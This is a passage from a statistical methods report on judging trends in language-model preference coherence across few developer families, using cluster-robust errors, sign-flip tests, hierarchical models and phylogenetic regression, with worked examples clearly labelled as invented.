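The lower limit on the variance is also higher when some families count more than others. A pooled line weights each family's slope in proportion to its partial leverage. By rank, the weights are 51% for Meta, 27% for Alibaba, 16% for OpenAI and 5% for Google. The limit is then 0.37·τ², compared with 0.25·τ² for equal weights, so the four families count as about 2.7 equally weighted ones (this report's own calculation).

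Nobody has estimated τ, the standard deviation of the true slopes across families, for preference coherence. In the newer sample, the estimated slopes for position bias differed between developers, even in sign, but were too imprecise to show whether the true slopes differ. We can still calculate how large τ would have to be to undermine the 2025 result. If capability and coherence are both measured in standard deviations, the slope equals the correlation, 0.756, and its ordinary standard error with 21 models is 0.15. With the uncertainty from varying slopes added, the 95% interval would reach zero at a τ of about 0.59. Roughly one family in ten would then have a falling trend, if slopes are normally distributed (this report's own calculation).

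That threshold for τ is probably too high, because it uses the multiplier 1.96, which is too small when the uncertainty comes from only four families. Better methods exist for building intervals from grouped data, but none is reliable in every case, according to *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026).

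## Intervals and tests when there are only a few families

Economists call groups of related observations clusters. Their standard method for handling them, the cluster-robust standard error, assumes that there are many clusters, but the coherence studies have only four to ten developers. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that the standard tests can give too many false positives with five to thirty clusters.

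### Cluster-robust standard errors with unequal families

A cluster-robust standard error allows any pattern of errors within a family and assumes only that errors are independent across families. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this the key assumption.

The formula becomes simple in a regression with family fixed effects. Let b_f be the slope of family f on its own, b̂ the within-family slope for all families together, and w_f the family's share of the within-family variation in capability. With G families, the squared standard error of b̂ is

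G/(G − 1) · Σ w_f² · (b_f − b̂)²

The method therefore estimates uncertainty from how far each family's slope lies from the combined slope. If all families have the same weight, the result is the ordinary standard error of the average of the G family slopes.

When families have unequal weights, a standard error computed from their distances to the combined slope is usually too small. Among the 21 ranked models in the 2025 study, the weights are 56% for Meta, 30% for Alibaba, 9% for OpenAI and 5% for Google (this report's calculation from ranks, grouping by developer). Because Meta's slope makes up most of the combined slope, Meta's distance from it is misleadingly small, and that distance counts most in the standard error.

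Bias-reduced (CR2) standard errors correct for this pull. In this regression, they divide each family's term in the sum by 1 − w_f, which multiplies Meta's term by 2.3 and Google's by 1.05, and they drop the factor G/(G − 1). The cluster jackknife, which computes a standard error from leave-one-family-out refits, instead divides each term by (1 − w_f)² and multiplies the total by (G − 1)/G.

The table shows how far off each method would be on average with the four weights above. The second column assumes that all models have independent errors of the same size. The third assumes that the uncertainty comes entirely from differences between the developers' true slopes. All figures are this report's own calculations.

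| Method | Independent errors | True slopes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cluster-robust | 12% too small | 24% too small |
| CR2 | Correct | 11% too small |
| Cluster jackknife | 18% too large | 8% too large |

The pattern agrees with the simulation evidence that MacKinnon and colleagues summarise. They write that the jackknife typically gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious, and that the usual version is still by far the most widely used.

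Even with a better standard error, a confidence interval based on only a few families needs a larger multiplier. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is right when the standard error is known almost exactly. Four slopes give a very rough estimate of their own spread, so the multiplier should come from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of families. It is 3.18 for four families and 2.78 for five. If all families have equal weight, their slopes follow a normal distribution, and there is no trend, a researcher who uses 1.96 will find a "significant" trend 14.5% of the time with four families and 12% with five (this report's own calculations).

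Even a multiplier of 3.18 is too small for the 2025 sample, because one family dominates it. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard method for estimating degrees of freedom, gives the CR2 standard error about 1.6 degrees of freedom with these four weights, instead of three (this report's calculation, assuming independent errors). The right multiplier is therefore between 4.3 (two degrees of freedom) and 12.7 (one), which makes the interval so wide that it would exclude zero for few trends.

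### The wild cluster bootstrap and its limit

A bootstrap can replace the t distribution with one built from the data. The most obvious method, resampling whole families with replacement, works badly with only four families. About 32% of the resamples would contain no Meta models, and fewer than 10% would contain all four developers (this report's calculations).

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family in every round. The researcher first fits the regression with the slope forced to zero and saves the residuals. Then, for each family, the researcher tosses a coin to either keep the signs of all its residuals or flip them all. Adding these residuals back to the fitted values gives an artificial dataset with no trend, but models in the same family still have related errors. The researcher fits the full regression to this dataset, calculates the t statistic with a cluster-robust standard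 error, and repeats the process many times with new coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose t statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including this test in most cases but note that it fails in some situations.

With few families, the coin tosses can produce only a small number of sign patterns. Four families allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives the same t statistic with the opposite sign.

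A simpler test takes each family's slope and checks how often randomly assigned signs give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. It assumes that without a trend, each slope would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With G families, the two-sided p-value can never be below 2/2^G, because the real pattern of signs and its mirror image always count.

| Families with a slope | Lowest possible p-value |
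|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The 21 ranked models of the 2025 study come from four developers, and only five of the developers in Wang and colleagues' sample have more than one model. In both samples, a sign-flip test on the developers' slopes could not reach the 5% level even if coherence rose steeply for every developer.

A t-test can reach that level because it makes a stronger assumption, that the slopes follow a normal distribution. Four invented slopes of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 would give a p-value far below 0.001, compared with 0.125 for the sign-flip test, but four slopes are too few to check the assumption. Splitting Llama and Qwen into versions would increase the number of sign patterns, but only by treating close relatives as independent.

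### One slope per family

The econometricians Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a method that needs no cluster-robust formula. The researcher fits a separate line to each family and runs an ordinary t-test on the slopes. Errors within a family can be related in any way, because each family contributes only one number to the test. The test remains valid at the 5% level even if the slopes differ in precision, as long as they are independent and roughly normal.

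Suppose four families have slopes of 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 and −0.05, in points of coherence per point of capability (invented numbers). Their average is 0.143 and their standard deviation is 0.152, so the standard error of the average is 0.152/√4 = 0.076. The 95% confidence interval is

0.143 ± 3.18 × 0.076 = −0.100 to 0.385

and the p-value is 0.16. The sign-flip test gives 0.25, since four of the 16 sign patterns produce an average at least this far from zero. Three of the four families have a rising trend, yet both tests are compatible with an average slope of zero.

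The method gives every family the same weight, which keeps Meta from dominating, but a family whose models have nearly equal capability scores can have a very inaccurate slope. For example, in the position bias data of Wang and colleagues, the slopes for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on Quora questions average −1.3 Elo points per index point, with a 95% interval from −9.8 to 7.2. The two Llama models have nearly equal capability scores but very different biases, so Meta's slope is about +206, and including it would raise the average to roughly +50. The averages and interval are this report's own calculations.

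It therefore makes sense to count a family only if its capability scores span a minimum range, and to choose that minimum before looking at any coherence scores. A size series usually meets this requirement easily.

### The slope of the next family

A confidence interval for the average slope indicates whether coherence rises with capability in a typical family. Predicting what will happen when a new developer scales up its models requires a prediction interval, which covers the slope of a single new family. A new family can differ from the average as much as the tested families differ from each other, so the interval has to include that spread as well as the uncertainty about the average.

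For the four invented slopes, the relevant standard deviation is 0.152 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.170, and the prediction interval is

0.143 ± 3.18 × 0.170 = −0.400 to 0.685

This interval is more than twice as wide as the confidence interval. The data are compatible with either a steep rise or a steep fall in the next family.

Testing more families narrows one of the two intervals more than the other. The next table changes only the number of families, with the average and standard deviation of the invented slopes held fixed.

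| Families | Confidence interval for the average slope | Prediction interval for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.10 to 0.38 | −0.40 to 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.06 to 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.44 |

With 16 families, the average slope is clearly positive, but a new family could still have a falling trend. Even with unlimited families, when the average would be known exactly, about 17% of families would have a falling trend (this report's own calculation). Warnings about future systems depend on the last column.

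The prediction interval is too wide for a new family's true slope, because the spread of the measured slopes includes measurement error. In practice, though, it may be too narrow, because it assumes that the new family comes from the same population as the tested ones and that the trend continues as a straight line. Both assumptions may fail for a frontier model that was trained in an unfamiliar way and has a capability score above all tested models.

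### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the average slope and the spread between families together. It gives each family its own intercept and its own slope, but treats both as draws from a common distribution:

y_i = (a + a_f) + (b + b_f)·x_i + e_i

Here a and b are the average family's intercept and slope, and a_f and b_f are family f's deviations from them. These deviations, called random intercepts and random slopes, follow normal distributions centred on zero. The standard deviation of b_f is τ, which measures how much the true slopes vary across families.

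The model moves each family's estimated slope towards the average, more strongly when the family's own data are imprecise. If the slopes are measured with variance s², a family's deviation from the average shrinks to τ²/(τ² + s²) of its measured size. Suppose each of the four invented slopes has a standard error of 0.10. The spread between them then implies a τ of about 0.115, and each deviation shrinks to 57%. The family with a measured slope of −0.05 ends up at +0.03, so information from the other three families changes its sign.

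This approach already exists in research on language models, though for accuracy rather than coherence. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, built a multiple-choice benchmark from exams in 91 languages and paired each question with an English translation. They wanted to know whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. For questions whose answers don't depend on the region, their model is

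log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + b₀_f + u + v + (β₁ + b₁_f)·log P + β₂·c + β₃·c·log P

P is the number of parameters, and c is 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for its English translation. The terms u and v are intercepts for the language and the question, and b₀_f and b₁_f are the family's own intercept and slope. Romanou and colleagues include these terms so that correlated answers don't make the intervals too narrow.

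The average slope, β₁, is 0.430, with a 95% interval from 0.138 to 0.727. If the regression uses the natural logarithm of model size, doubling the size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.35 (this report's calculation). The slopes of the six families vary widely.

| Family | Models | Slope on log model size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
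| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |

These six slopes average 0.33, close to the average-family slope of 0.336 from a version without question intercepts. As a rough check, the one-slope-per-family method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.50 for the average and a prediction interval from −0.11 to 0.78 for a new family (this report's own calculations). Shrinkage has pulled the six slopes together, so the true spread is probably larger. Higher accuracy on exam questions is one of the best-established effects of model size, but six families are still too few to rule out a flat slope in a seventh.

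The statistical model also lacks a separate term for each language model, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to copy it. If one Llama model is unusually good for its size, thousands of its answers will reflect that, but the equation treats their departures from the family's line as independent noise. This makes the slopes look more precise than they are. Four of the six families have only two models, and a line through two points fits perfectly, so these families give no information about how far models stray from their family's line. A coherence regression that uses one score per model does not need the separate term, because e_i already includes each model's own deviation.

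### Assumptions about the spread between families

A few families provide little information about τ, so the result depends on what the researcher assumes about it. Without a prior on τ, the best-fitting value can be exactly zero, and the hierarchical model then becomes an ordinary regression without any warning. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, encountered this in simulated data. The questions came in related groups, but the fitted model could still estimate the variation between groups as zero.

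Bayesian methods avoid this by using a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values of τ are plausible. The prior can have a large effect. The next table uses the four invented slopes again, each with a standard error of 0.10, and a prior under which all values of τ between zero and an upper limit are equally likely. The probabilities are this report's own calculations.

| Upper limit on τ | Chance that the average slope is negative | Chance that a new family's slope is negative |
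|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 22% |

From the same four slopes, assuming that families differ little gives near certainty that coherence rises with capability on average, while allowing larger differences gives a one-in-five chance that it falls in the next family. If 16 families had slopes with the same average and spread, the chance of a negative average slope would be below 1% under all three priors.

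Romanou and colleagues describe the family effects as normal with a mean of zero but do not state a prior for their spread. They also fitted the model with variational inference, a fast approximation that often understates uncertainty. With six families, both the prior and the approximation could noticeably change the width of the interval for β₁. Studies of preference coherence would have a similar number of families, so they should report results under at least two priors for the spread, including one that allows large differences between families.

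### Phylogenetic regression

Family effects treat all members of a family as equally related. Biologists face the same difficulty with species, and Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution in his 1985 paper *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. He pointed out that the differences between related species can be independent even though the species themselves are not. If two sister species split from a common ancestor, subtracting one's trait value from the other's cancels out everything they inherited from that ancestor. The same works for the difference between two pairs of sister species. Dividing each difference by its expected size, which depends on how long ago the two lines split, makes the differences comparable.

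Take four invented models, two from each of two families.

| Family | Capability scores | Coherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50 | 70, 69 |
| B | 70, 80 | 88, 87 |

Within each family, coherence falls by 1 point over 10 points of capability. Between the family averages, it rises by 18 points over 30. The four models therefore provide three independent comparisons, two of which slope downwards and one upwards. The weight of the between-family comparison depends on the length of the branch that a family's members share, relative to each model's own branch.

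| Length of the shared branch | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited | −0.10 |

With no shared branch, the models are unrelated and the method gives the pooled slope. As the shared branch gets longer, the families' averages can differ more by chance, so the difference between them gets less weight and the estimate moves towards the within-family slope of −0.10. A phylogenetic regression extends this method to any tree.

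Linguists use the same methods for human languages. In *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026), the standard example is an apparent link between the number of people who speak a language and the number of distinct sounds it uses. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation is 0.39 if all languages count as independent. A hierarchical model splits it into 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. A phylogenetic model gives 0.58 between families and −0.04 along the branches of the tree (95% interval −0.10 to 0.02). Jäger concludes that population does not directly affect the number of sounds and that a third factor, probably connected to geography and history, produced the correlation between families.

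The coherence studies could have the same problem even if their intervals are narrow. The 1,182 languages gave the pooled correlation a very narrow interval (0.34 to 0.44), but that correlation still didn't describe the relationship within families.

Modelling relatedness in more detail can also recover a trend that a simpler model leaves uncertain. For example, languages that add more prefixes to words also tend to place words like "in" before the noun. With family effects alone, the within-family correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. With a tree that included the relationships inside each family, the estimate was 0.35 and the interval narrowed to between 0.07 and 0.62, which excludes zero.

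Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021) also found agreement between the two levels in *A surprisal-duration trade-off across and within the world's languages*, which covers 600 languages from 69 families. They found that speakers take longer over less predictable sounds, both across languages and, separately, within 319 of them. No language showed the reverse. A coherence trend that appeared within about half of all model families and reversed in none would be much stronger evidence than a high pooled correlation.

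### Model ancestry as a network

A language model can inherit from several others at once, so language models don't form a strict family tree. For example, DeepSeek released versions of Llama and Qwen models that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. These models get their starting weights from one developer and much of their later behaviour from another. Shared web data also links nearly all developers.

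A tree cannot represent a model that descends from two unrelated models. In a tree, the expected similarity of two models depends on the length of the branch they share, so among any three models the two lowest similarities must be equal. Suppose a distilled model has a similarity of 0.5 to its base model and 0.5 to its teacher, and the base and teacher are unrelated. The two lowest similarities are then 0 and 0.5, so a tree would have to omit the distilled model's link to one parent or add a false link between the parents.

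The same difficulty arises for human languages, which borrow from their neighbours. Jäger acknowledges that phylogenetic methods don't account for such contact and that research on combining them with geographic data is at an early stage. His tree, which he derived from word lists, is also imperfect, since only 59 of the 84 language families with at least four languages in it form a single branch. He defends it as a description of which languages are likely to be similar rather than a faithful history. The trees Yax and colleagues built from models' outputs could serve the same purpose for models.

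The regression can use any consistent table of correlations between the models' errors, not only one derived from a tree, so a researcher could combine similarity in weights, outputs and training data. Twenty models are too few to estimate how much each kind of similarity matters for coherence, so the researcher would have to try several plausible tables and see whether the slope changes.

Links between developers also undermine the simpler methods, since cluster-robust errors, sign flips and separate family slopes all assume independent families. One remedy is to merge developers whose models are closely linked, but losing even one family matters when there are so few. Merging two of four families leaves three, which raises the multiplier for the confidence interval from 3.18 to 4.30 and the lowest possible sign-flip p-value from 0.125 to 0.25.

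### Error bars on questions and on families

Researchers who evaluate language models already use clustered standard errors, but mostly for related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from all the questions that could have been asked. Many benchmarks contain several questions about the same text or the same question in several languages. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

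The same correction would be useful for cycle probability. In Wang and colleagues' Quora data, each pairwise choice appears in eight triplets, so treating the triplets as independent would make each model's score look too precise. But the correction affects only the estimated precision of each score and doesn't add any families to the regression.

Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's method from two models to any number. He treats questions as a random sample but the models as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to the models tested. In his example, six models answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 15 pairwise differences in accuracy, five were significant before he corrected for the number of comparisons and three were significant after. The six models come from three developers, and some are tuned versions of others in the sample, but this doesn't invalidate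 a ranking of these six. Romanou and colleagues go further by including family intercepts and slopes, which a regression of coherence on capability needs.

### What a study should report

With the following information, readers could judge a coherence trend without having to guess how much the families matter:

- The rule used to define families, the number of families, and the number of models and range of capability scores in each.
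- The pooled, within-family and between-family slopes, together with the share of the variation in capability that lies within families.
- The slope after leaving out each family in turn.
- A confidence interval for the average slope and a prediction interval for a new family, with the method and the number of degrees of freedom behind each.
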